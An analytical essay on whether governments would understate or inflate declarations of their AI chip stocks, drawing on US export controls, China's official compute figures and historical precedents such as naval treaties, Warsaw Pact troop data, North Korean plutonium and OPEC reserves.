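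If smuggling to China were exposed, the sellers would face penalties and China would lose the supply route. In the year to May 2026, the Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China, according to Fortune (2026). More than half of that was a single fine on Applied Materials, an American company that had shipped chipmaking equipment.

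Exposure can also lead to new laws. After investigating chip smuggling, the House Select Committee on China recommended several bills, including one that would let the Commerce Department restrict cloud access as it does exports. Another, the SCALE Act, would tie American export limits to China's production capacity, so China could not import advanced chips for which it had no large-scale alternative. If the SCALE Act became law, China would gain by overstating what its factories can make, even while hiding smuggled chips.

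### Chips hosted for restricted users

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad that they could not legally import. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* reported that until November 2026, foreign data centres could legally provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Neither the companies nor the data centres had much to hide from export-control officials, and a host country could include the chips in its total without getting anyone into trouble.

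The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November changed that. Foreign data centres now need a licence to give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get a licence, although news reports disagree about the effective date. The department exempted systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

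The same rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report certain details.

A host government now has a reason to be vague about which chips serve Chinese customers, because declaring them would give American officials a list of data centres to investigate. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, and analysts there fear that closer scrutiny will slow growth. Tenants would be easiest to leave out of a declaration, since the data centres themselves are hard to hide.

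But the rule also rewards openness. When American officials decide on a licence, they consider how well the country enforces export controls and how closely it cooperates with them. The day after the announcement, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government tracks the advanced chips used in Singapore's data centres and could help the United States check them. A government that wants to keep buying chips legally may benefit more from an accurate declaration than from a low one.

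Singapore also shows that an accurate declaration can look false. In 2025 it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips, because most chips that companies bought through Singapore never entered the country. If Singapore declared its true stock, anyone comparing it with Nvidia's sales would suspect a large under-declaration.

### Declared chips can become limited chips, or targets

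A government also has to consider what other countries might do with its declared total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a draft treaty to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes such AI could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site.

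The treaty would also ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Running at half their 16-bit speed on average, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach that limit, but 1,000 would take only 23 days.

A government could therefore keep the ability to train a large model without the coalition's permission by hiding 1,000 chips, but would lose it by declaring its whole stock. In a stock of 1.9 million, that is one chip in 1,900, few enough for an official to hide among clerical errors. Such a treaty would tempt governments to under-declare even if they could hide only a small share of their chips. Some governments have hidden weapons from arms-control inspectors in a similar way, although the record of past treaties is mixed.

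Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They also don't rely on honest declarations, and would add power monitoring, intelligence and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). Their draft treaty is still evidence of a motive to under-declare, because a government asked for its total today can read what others have proposed to do with it. Its officials might reasonably start with a low figure in case a limit follows, although this would hurt them if the limit were a percentage of the declared total.

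States could plausibly fear that a list of their sites would help an enemy choose targets. The draft treaty provides for disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed", and its register of chips could serve as a guide to what to disrupt. But this fear gives states no reason to understate a total that includes no locations, and only a weak reason to hide their largest sites, which outsiders can often find. Epoch AI already tracks 96 large AI data centres around the world, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. A government would gain most by leaving out smaller or military sites that no outsider had noticed.

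### What about prestige and investment?

A government may be able to advertise its compute in general while under-declaring it in detail, and so avoid losing the prestige, foreign investment and deterrence it would give up by hiding its compute altogether.

Chinese scientists published research they had done on their country's exascale supercomputers, and Dongarra found them "quite proud of the machines they have". Outsiders could tell from their papers that the machines existed and roughly how they were built. But the operators didn't run the standard tests, so nobody knew exactly how fast the machines were. China got some credit for them without a ranking that might provoke Washington.

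LineShine, which brought China headlines as the world's fastest supercomputer, shows that a government can even publish an exact number at little risk if that number reveals little about its AI compute. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) reported a speed of 2.198 exaflops. That speed is for 64-bit numbers, which suit scientific simulations, while AI mostly uses shorter ones. On a test closer to AI work, LineShine reached 7.92 exaflops and came fourth, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is about what 8,000 H100s could do at full speed. Chips rarely run at full speed, so matching LineShine would take more of them, but even 16,000 would be less than 1% of the 1.9 million H100-equivalents that China probably had at the end of 2025.

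This works less well for commercial AI. A state laboratory can be vague in public because its funder already knows the details. A company that wants outside investors has to tell them how many chips it will have, of what type and when, and rival states can add up these announcements. They can also make their own estimates, as Epoch AI did when it put the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. A government that let its companies announce the capacity of each site would have to declare at least the total, unless it could persuade rivals that the companies had exaggerated.

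## The case for expecting over-declaration

Chinese laboratories kept their fastest supercomputers off a foreign ranking for several years, until LineShine appeared in June 2026. But the Chinese government announces a national total for AI computing power every few months, and officials often add that it is the second largest in the world. People who expect over-declaration would call the announcements more typical of governments than the secrecy. They think most governments gain more than they lose by appearing to have more chips, so declared totals will usually be too high.

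### What a large figure can bring

Mahnken argues in *Selective Disclosure* that rivals who don't know about a country's secret weapons will underestimate it, and may become confident enough to attack. A government can prevent this by showing some of what it has. Mahnken's examples are the American B-1, F-117 and B-2 aircraft and a series of missile-defence tests. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu find in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that a state may reveal a secret capability in a crisis to avoid using force, to lower the risks of a standoff or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state that feels weak therefore has good reason to display its capabilities, and reason to exaggerate them if it has little to show.

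Both works concern capabilities that exist. Inventing capabilities helps a state only while rivals can't check, as when the Soviet Union exaggerated its bombers and missiles in the 1950s. Chips also frighten people less than bombers do, so a large compute total is more likely to deter by making pressure look pointless. Suppose a rival considers banning chip sales to Lindmark, the invented country. The ban would cost the rival's own chipmakers money, which would be worthwhile only if Lindmark couldn't manage without their chips. The case for a ban therefore weakens as Lindmark appears to have more chips.

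According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argued on a podcast that China already has enough compute to build leading models. Nvidia would profit if American politicians concluded that they might as well allow more chip sales there. But the same belief can lead to harsher policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has proposed holding China's total AI compute to 10% of America's.

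Investors may reward a high declared total. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that China had 1,882 exaflops (EFLOPS) of "intelligent computing power", its term for compute suited to AI. Two days later, shares in several computing companies jumped, one by its daily limit of 20% within five minutes, according to 陳, in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*. The government had also just published a policy on saving energy, so the rise can't be attributed to the compute total alone.

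Cities compete in the same way. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, advertises more than 125 EFLOPS of computing power and first place in a national index of green computing (廉, 2026). It also offers 128 million yuan a year in subsidies and a 3 billion yuan industry fund, and says it has trained more than 20,000 people for computing jobs. A large compute total helps persuade companies and engineers that the city is worth moving to.

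To chip sellers, a country that claims to have plenty of chips may look as if it needs fewer, so a government that wants to buy has more reason to exaggerate its plans than its stock. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends that the United States seek partnerships with Brazil and India, partly because of their "strong AI ambitions". The United Arab Emirates paired a plan for an enormous data-centre campus with a deal to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If ambitious plans help countries get chips, governments will advertise them, and some of those plans may end up in their declarations.

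### China's official total

The latest Chinese figure is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座* (2026) reported it from a ministry press conference on 20 October. Xinhua (2026) labelled the June total "FP16", meaning operations on 16-bit numbers, and the other totals presumably use the same format.

The September total is labeled as 16-bit, and an H100's 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the total equals about 2.6 million H100s. Without the label, a reader might assume it was an 8-bit total and calculate 1.3 million.

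The table's total for June 2025 comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), the December 2025 total from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the March 2026 total from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the June 2026 total from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The September 2025 figure follows from the 146% growth rate.

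| End of | EFLOPS, 16-bit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The rise of about 540,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 looks odd. It is larger than the rise in any of the three quarters that followed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese factories had supplied about 900,000 H100-equivalents in all, mostly since early 2024, and that smugglers brought in about 312,000 during 2025. Together, the two sources averaged roughly 190,000 a quarter.

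There are innocent explanations. Production was growing, and some chips probably sat in warehouses before anyone installed them. A different agency, the National Data Administration, also reported the December figure and may have counted more sites. But 2025 was the last year of a five-year plan, when officials had the most reason to report good results, and a rush of overly optimistic declarations would look much the same.

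### Outside estimates of the same stock

The ministry doesn't publish the types of chip behind its total, so outsiders have to work them out. ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country: the 452,000 that were smuggled, about 460,000 bought legally abroad, and 904,000 from Chinese factories, of which Huawei made about 700,000. Chinese companies also rented about a million abroad, which brings the total to 2.8 million. The official figure for December, 1.6 million, is about a tenth lower than ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside the country.

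A second, separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, also arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it only weakly confirms the figure. The workload needs only about 558,000, and the author gets 2.8 million by assuming that a fifth of China's chips are in use at any moment. A share of 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million.

Newer estimates are further from the official figure. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a million of them rented abroad. That leaves about 3.6 million in China, a million more than the ministry's September total, though the two figures may measure chips differently.

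Only figures from the market research company IDC suggest over-declaration. IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, a rise of 87.9%, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, and the official total was 16% higher. By September the ministry's reported total had already passed IDC's forecast for the whole year. Inspur sells servers and has no obvious reason to understate growth, so the gap is worth taking seriously.

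These comparisons don't show that China inflates its national total, but they don't show that the total is accurate either, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports and domestic chips from the official December total leaves about 240,000 H100-equivalents for smuggled chips, roughly half of ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate and well under half of Epoch AI's. If the ministry had left out 300,000 smuggled chips and accepted 300,000 nonexistent ones reported by local governments, its total would still be correct.

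Outsiders can't yet rule out over-declaration, because they can match little of the compute stock to particular machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared its list of Chinese systems with IDC's national total and found that the list covered only 20% of that total in 2024 and less in earlier years. Some of the rest is in clusters too small for the list.

### Idle and half-empty data centres

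Chinese media have reported widely on idle data centres. China has more than 500 AI computing centres in operation, and an Inspur research institute puts their average use at about 30%, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). In one park in western China, a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips has equipment in less than 20% of its racks. The ministry, however, puts the use of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4%.

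These figures probably measure different things. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five ways to measure use: how many racks hold equipment, how much of the equipment is running, how hard the chips work, how much of that work is training rather than waiting or recovering from faults, and how much of the capacity earns money. It describes a centre designed for about 1,000 chips, where less than half of the racks hold equipment and the servers in them are less than 30% used. If chips are spread evenly across the racks, the owner could report about 1,000 chips based on the design, fewer than 500 based on what is installed, or fewer than 150 based on what is used.

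Of these three numbers, only the 1,000 would be over-declaration, and only if the owner knew it was too high. Idle chips that work are still usable compute, and a rival would be right to worry about them because the owner could use them for a big training run. Empty racks contain no compute. Reports of low use are therefore strong evidence of waste but much weaker evidence of inflation.

China's utilisation figures also cover only some of its AI chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, estimates that AI centres offered about 3.8 billion card-hours (hours of one chip's time) in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%. But about 430,000 chips running continuously would provide 3.8 billion card-hours in a year, and ChinaTalk's figures imply that China had more than four million AI chips by the end of 2025. The estimate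 probably leaves out most of the chips that big technology companies run for themselves. Alibaba's chief executive says that hardly any of the chips in its cloud servers are idle.

In November 2026 a manager at a Shanghai computing company told a conference that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. CAICT, a state institute, singled out centres built by local governments or state-owned platforms in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), so Beijing has known about the problem for at least a year.

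Even a busy chip may do less than its specification suggests. In arithmetic speed, Huawei's 910B is about a third as fast as Nvidia's H100, and its 910C about three quarters as fast. World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs finding that servers with these chips produce between a sixth and a third as much text a day as servers with Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. If the lower figure belongs to the weaker chip, both chips deliver about half of what they would contribute to an official total. Guancha adds that a thousand badly connected chips may achieve less than two hundred well-tuned ones.

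China could honestly report its total compute in 16-bit operations and still look stronger than it is, and few officials would want to correct that impression.

### How inflation enters from below

According to Huxiu, Chinese local governments judge data-centre projects by the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical speed, while the companies that might use them care about price and actual use. An official who reports a large centre is therefore judged well even if it never finds a customer. In 2024 Chinese buyers put out tenders for 458 AI computing projects, and one county in Shandong planned a 1.5-billion-yuan centre.

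National targets add to the pressure to over-declare. In September 2026 the ministry set a goal of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, more than six times the 2025 figure, according to Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度*. One of its expert advisers warned against duplicate investment and idle capacity. If provinces receive a share of such a target, they will want to at least report meeting it.

Small exaggerations also compound as figures pass up through levels of government. Suppose operators report their design capacity, which is 10% more than they have installed. The city adds 10% to the total to include a centre that will open next month, and the province does the same. The ministry then receives a figure that is 33% too high. Declaring it is an honest error if the ministry believes it, but the country has over-declared if the ministry's statisticians know about the inflation and leave the figure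 alone because it looks good.

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, shows how easily planned capacity can be mistaken for existing capacity. Its data centres have about 12.5 gigawatts "in operation and planned", which Huxiu compares with about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. Anyone who copied the larger number into a table of existing capacity could overstate the city's total by a factor of ten. In August 2026 a campus there "officially entered operation" with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, and a busy official might copy a figure from its opening announcement.

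The evidence so far shows motive and opportunity, but it includes no proven case of a province sending Beijing a false compute total. Beijing also has ways to check. The ministry announced in September 2026 that it now monitors computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Inventing a centre will be difficult if software reads the machines directly, but the old incentives remain if local offices just fill in an online form.

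The platforms that pool Chinese computing power reach much less than the official total. One run by the National Data Administration monitored 1,129 facilities but could assign work to only 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the total at the end of 2025. UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) reports that another national platform had gathered 362 EFLOPS, or 14%, by September 2026. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their machines off a public platform, so the remaining 86% need not be fictitious, but the government can't prove it exists by running work on it through the platform.

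### Announced capacity and built capacity

World Journal reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres individually and found that developers had delivered 24 gigawatts. Another 20 gigawatts were under construction or in planning, and 30 gigawatts had only been announced. These figures cover data centres of all kinds. Only about a third of the 74 gigawatts that someone could quote exists, and some of that is short of chips, since Goldman Sachs found that customers were filling new space more slowly than expected.

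Elsewhere, the numbers that governments promote are mostly promises. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up projects of a gigawatt or more in six countries.

| Country | Announced gigawatts |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 |
| India | 5 |
| South Korea | 4 |
| Canada | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 2.5 |

The Emirati plan shows that announced capacity can take years to install. If an advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and the equipment around it, the 5-gigawatt campus could power 2.5 million chips. At 500,000 chips a year, filling it would take five years, even if every chip in the deal went there. Egan noted in July 2025 that the details and security measures of the Emirati and Saudi deals were still under discussion. Europe 2031 warns that such projects may be more likely to fail than American or European ones.

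Prestige gives middle-ranking countries more reason to over-declare than it gives China. China would still be second if it inflated its total by 10%, because it is far behind the United States and far ahead of everyone else. Canada and Saudi Arabia are only a tenth of a gigawatt apart, and a government in the middle of the table could pass two rivals by counting a single unfinished campus.

### Is an advertisement a declaration?

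A sceptic could fairly object that none of this concerns declarations. Officials who address investors face no penalty for optimism and no agreed counting rule, and a government might exaggerate at press conferences and still fill in a treaty form carefully. Companies do the same when they advertise one figure and give their auditors another.

But declarations that advertise a country's computing power also reach its rivals. After the ministry announced its 1,882 EFLOPS in April, the South China Morning Post calculated that this was more than 6,000 times the capacity shown by China's TOP500 entries, and some experts suspected a hidden "dark pool" of computing power. Jack Dongarra pointed out that AI figures, which count operations on shorter numbers, usually look larger than ordinary supercomputing figures. The announcement excited investors but also alarmed foreign observers, partly because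 they misunderstood the figure.

China still publishes its total compute. On 23 November 2026, a week after Washington tightened its chip rules, the vice-president of a Chinese industry research centre repeated the 2,592 EFLOPS figure at a conference and predicted nearly 10,000 by 2030, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. If Chinese officials feared alarm as much as the case for under-declaration implies, they could stop announcing a total, just as the laboratories stopped submitting test results. They may publish a total without chip types or locations because it brings prestige and reveals very little about smuggling.

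Advertising a large compute total would make it awkward to declare a smaller one later. Suppose an agreement with a cap came into force and China declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents after advertising 2.6 million. Rivals would ask about the other 1.1 million. Beijing could say that it had exaggerated, but this would embarrass the ministry and upset investors, and rivals might not believe it. An advertised total therefore acts as a floor under later declarations, as do the sites that satellites have found.

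If the counting rule is open, a state can easily declare less than the floor. China could reduce 2.6 million to about 800,000 by counting only chips in use, at the 30% rate that Inspur's institute found. It could take off about a quarter by rating its domestic chips at half their nominal speed, on the grounds that they deliver no more. It could also count only its 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Chinese publications have already made the case for such deductions in articles that complain about waste. A government that had boasted for years could cite these articles to explain why its real capacity was so modest, and a rival would find it hard to tell whether the government had lied in its boasts or in its correction.

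## The case that the use made of the figure decides the direction

On the third view, governments have no fixed bias and distort each figure in whichever direction benefits them. The same government might boast of its chips to investors and later tell arms controllers that half of them barely work, only because its audience has changed. In the simple model, the use of a figure determines *a*, the net gain from looking stronger, and therefore whether the government inflates or understates the figure.

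With the same chips, officials and rivals, a country could gain by understating its compute under one treaty and by inflating it under another. Lindmark, the invented country, has 95,000 H100-equivalents on its soil. If a treaty capped every country at 80,000, Lindmark would have to give up 15,000, and it could avoid the loss by declaring 80,000. If the treaty instead ordered every country to cut its declared stock by a fifth, an honest Lindmark would have to come down to 76,000. If it declared 120,000, its limit would be 96,000 and it could keep every chip, provided nobody checked the baseline.

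This view is easy to fit to almost any case, because anyone who already knows which way a government lied can usually find a use that explains it. A fair test requires working out which direction a rule rewards before looking at the figure declared under it. The most useful cases are those in which the same government had reason to understate a figure for one purpose and inflate it for another.

### Warship tonnage

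The naval treaties between the world wars are a good test because they specified how to measure a ship's weight. The Washington treaty of 1922 defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship fully manned and armed, with ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A government that declared a false weight under that rule couldn't easily claim to have measured differently.

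The London treaty of 1930 allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers, which it had already used up, and 100,450 tons of light cruisers. Japan designed the four Mogami-class ships as light cruisers and declared them at 8,500 tons each. Historians generally put the design at about 9,500 tons and the finished ships at about 11,000, above the 10,000-ton limit for any cruiser. About 1,000 tons per ship therefore looks like a deliberate lie from the start. The designers hadn't planned the rest, but Japan didn't report it either. Across the class, the gap came to about 10,000 tons, a tenth of Japan's allowance for light cruisers. The treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and from 1939 Japan replaced the ships' 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones, which made them heavy cruisers.

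Germany did much the same. A 1935 agreement allowed it a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, and a second agreement in 1937 limited its battleships to 35,000 tons each. It declared the Bismarck at exactly 35,000 tons, but German records later showed that the ship's standard displacement was about 41,000 tons.

Both lies fit the third view, but the limits gave every signatory a reason to lie, and not all of them did. The first American heavy cruisers built under the 10,000-ton limit were about 900 tons below it because their designers had been too careful about weight. A limit gives a government a reason to understate, but we can't tell from the limit alone which governments will do so.

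Japan also kept hiding its ships after the treaty limits ended. It began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in late 1937. Early in 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked whether it was building anything above 35,000 tons, and it refused to say. A true answer would not have revealed a violation, but it would have prompted the others to build bigger ships too. Fear of alarming rivals, the main argument of the first view, explains the refusal better than any official use of the figure.

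### Troops in Central Europe

Agreed counting rules are rarer than the naval treaties suggest. In 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes how the talks stalled over troop numbers. The West opened with an estimate of 925,000 Pact ground troops in the area. In December 1973 the CIA and American military intelligence revised the estimate to 927,000 (CIA, 1973). The Pact offered no data until June 1976, when it declared 805,000.

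The West wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. The Warsaw Pact would have had to remove 105,000 soldiers under its own figure, and more than 260,000 under the West's, which had risen in the meantime. The Pact could therefore have kept more than 150,000 additional soldiers if its lower count was accepted.

But the Pact hadn't accepted that ceiling when it declared 805,000. It was asking for both sides to cut by the same percentage, about 17%. If a treaty had used the declared figures as its baseline, a higher declaration would have given the Pact a higher limit, as with Lindmark under the second treaty. On a narrow reading of the third view, the Pact should have inflated its figure.

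The argument that the figure supported explains the choice better. The Pact justified equal cuts by claiming that the two alliances were already equal. Brady puts the West's share of the cuts at 91,000, which implies about 791,000 NATO ground troops, so a Pact total of 805,000 supported the claim and one above 950,000 would have contradicted it. In 1978 the Pact accepted the 700,000 ceiling on condition that the West accepted its data. Predicting the direction of an error requires knowing what the government is trying to prove as well as what the treaty says.

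Nobody established that the Pact was lying. Brady suggests that the gap may have arisen because the two sides counted by different rules. The West counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that normally belongs to ground forces. A uniformed conscript who worked on building sites could therefore appear in the Western total but not in the Pact's. The CIA revision also cut about 10,000 men from the estimate of East German ground forces because analysts had decided that air-defence troops belonged with the air force.

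In 1980 both alliances updated their data, and the gap was still about 150,000. This proves little, since a government would repeat the gap whether it was using the same counting rule or telling the same lie. Figures for each division might have settled the matter, but when the West asked for them, the Pact replied that the West was using the dispute to learn how the Pact's forces were organised.

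Bluth, a professor of international studies who used East German military archives, found that the Pact sought to preserve its advantages in these talks while constraining West Germany's forces. He also found that the Pact's own papers gave inconsistent accounts of the balance. One internal document from 1987 showed NATO with a 1.5-fold superiority, using figures quite different from those in other Pact papers. Officials with several totals at hand could choose one without inventing anything.

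Warsaw Pact leaders changed their minds about misstating their military strength once they expected to be found out. *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, telling his allies in Warsaw that July that published figures had to be exact. He explained that the opponent knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. Western intelligence would notice if the Pact published too little, and on-site inspections would expose it if it published too much to play down what it lacked. "We can no longer hide anything," he said. He evidently thought the Pact might be tempted to publish figures that were either too low or too high.

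The Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on 30 January 1989. A US official called them "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, although they differed significantly from NATO's, especially in their estimate of NATO's strength. The Pact still claimed rough parity, a claim that NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, rejected in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*. A government that can no longer adjust its own total can still adjust its estimate of the other side's. For example, a government that feared being labelled the "second-largest AI power" could declare its own chip stock accurately and estimate its rival's at twice the true size.

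The Vienna talks ended a few days later without an agreement. By then NATO had become less interested in agreeing on a starting total. A European diplomat told the *Los Angeles Times* ("East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data") that the alliance now cared more about limits and ways of verifying them.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea had stronger reasons to under-declare its plutonium, and inspectors caught it with physical evidence. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which then places it under inspection. A government therefore can't easily use declared plutonium in a bomb. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes.

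The agency's inspectors took samples from the plant and dated them. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated that the plant had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium North Korea had shown. The agency concluded that North Korea had separated more than it had declared but couldn't say whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought the difference might be enough for one or two bombs.

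In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea is known to have declared too little plutonium in 1992, but no inspector has since established how much it had.

North Korea later faced the opposite incentive. It left the treaty in January 2003, and that autumn it announced that it had extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods to strengthen its deterrent. In January 2004 it let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, handle a jar that it said contained some of that plutonium. The same government had denied separating more than 90 grams when a true figure would have exposed its stock to inspectors, and it advertised kilograms once it wanted to deter. This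 is the closest thing on record to an experiment, but only the earlier denial was a proven lie. Hecker couldn't confirm everything his hosts told him, but the later claims were plausible, so North Korea may have switched from hiding its plutonium to telling the truth about it.

### Oil reserves and oil quotas

Countries have an incentive to declare more if their share of a quota depends on what they declare. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, began to limit its members' output in 1982, and members argued about whether the shares should reflect reserves, production capacity, population or need for money. Nobody outside the governments audited the reserves. Over the next few years, six members reported sudden jumps in theirs.

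| Country | Year of the jump | Reserves before, billion barrels | Reserves after, billion barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 67 | 93 |
| Venezuela | 1985 | 28 | 55 |
| Iran | 1986 | 59 | 93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 33 | 97 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 72 | 100 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 170 | 255 |

Together these countries added about 264 billion barrels without announcing discoveries of similar size. Sceptics such as the geologist Colin Campbell blamed the quotas. The order of the increases supports their explanation, since a member that keeps its figure unchanged while its neighbours raise theirs is in a weaker position when shares are negotiated. Several countries also reported almost the same total year after year while pumping billions of barrels, which would be accurate only if they happened to add about as much new oil as they pumped.

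The defence of the higher figures is that the old ones were too low. Until the 1970s, Western companies ran most of these fields and had commercial reasons to report reserves cautiously. After governments took over, their engineers could re-estimate how much oil was recoverable. Some governments may also have started to count probable oil along with proven oil, which alone could account for much of a jump. OPEC also never adopted a formula that set quotas directly from reserves. Members bargained, and reserves were one argument among several, so a government gained less from declaring an extra billion barrels than the sceptics' account implies.

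Later evidence differs between members. In 2006 the trade newsletter Petroleum Intelligence Weekly reported internal Kuwaiti documents that put the country's remaining oil at about 48 billion barrels, roughly half the official figure, with only about half of that fully proven. Kuwaiti officials disputed the report. In Saudi Arabia, consultants hired by the state oil company before it sold shares certified about 263 billion barrels in its fields in 2019. The country had pumped nearly 100 billion barrels since its reported reserves jumped in 1988, so the 1988 figure looks cautious in hindsight, unless later discoveries and better methods made up the difference. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had the same motive and reported the same kind of jump, yet one figure may have been false and the other true. A change in the rewarded direction is therefore a reason to check a figure, but it doesn't prove a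 lie by itself.

Quotas also gave OPEC members a reason to understate their production, because a member that pumps more than its share would want to hide the excess. Officials in the same ministry could therefore gain from overstating reserves and understating output. Members have broken their quotas so often that OPEC tracks production through outside estimates as well as members' own reports.

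### National income

A few dramatic cases can't show how common misreporting is, but economists have looked for it across many countries by comparing national income with the light that satellites record at night. Richer economies give off more light, which governments would find hard to fake. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, found that the same increase in light goes with a larger rise in reported income in autocracies, even after controlling for many other differences between countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An economy that really grew by 4% would then report 5.4%, and after ten years its reported output would be about 14% too high.

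Martinez doesn't show any particular statistician falsifying figures, so an unmeasured difference between autocracies and democracies could still explain part of the result. His stronger evidence is in an earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), which found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid. If the only problem were poor statistics, the gap wouldn't necessarily widen when a government had more to gain.

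The result on aid fits with a study of the opposite error, understated income. Donors sort countries by income and give the poorest cheaper loans and more grants. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, argue that some governments, especially those that depend on aid, may therefore prefer data that places them in a lower group. They call this "aid-seeking data management". Suppose cheap loans stop at an income of $1,200 a person. A government whose true figure is $1,250 could keep the loans by understating it by 4%, while one at $3,000 would gain nothing from any believable understatement. The incentive therefore applies only to countries near the line. Once a country is clearly past it, growth brings prestige without reducing aid, and this is when Martinez finds more inflated figures.

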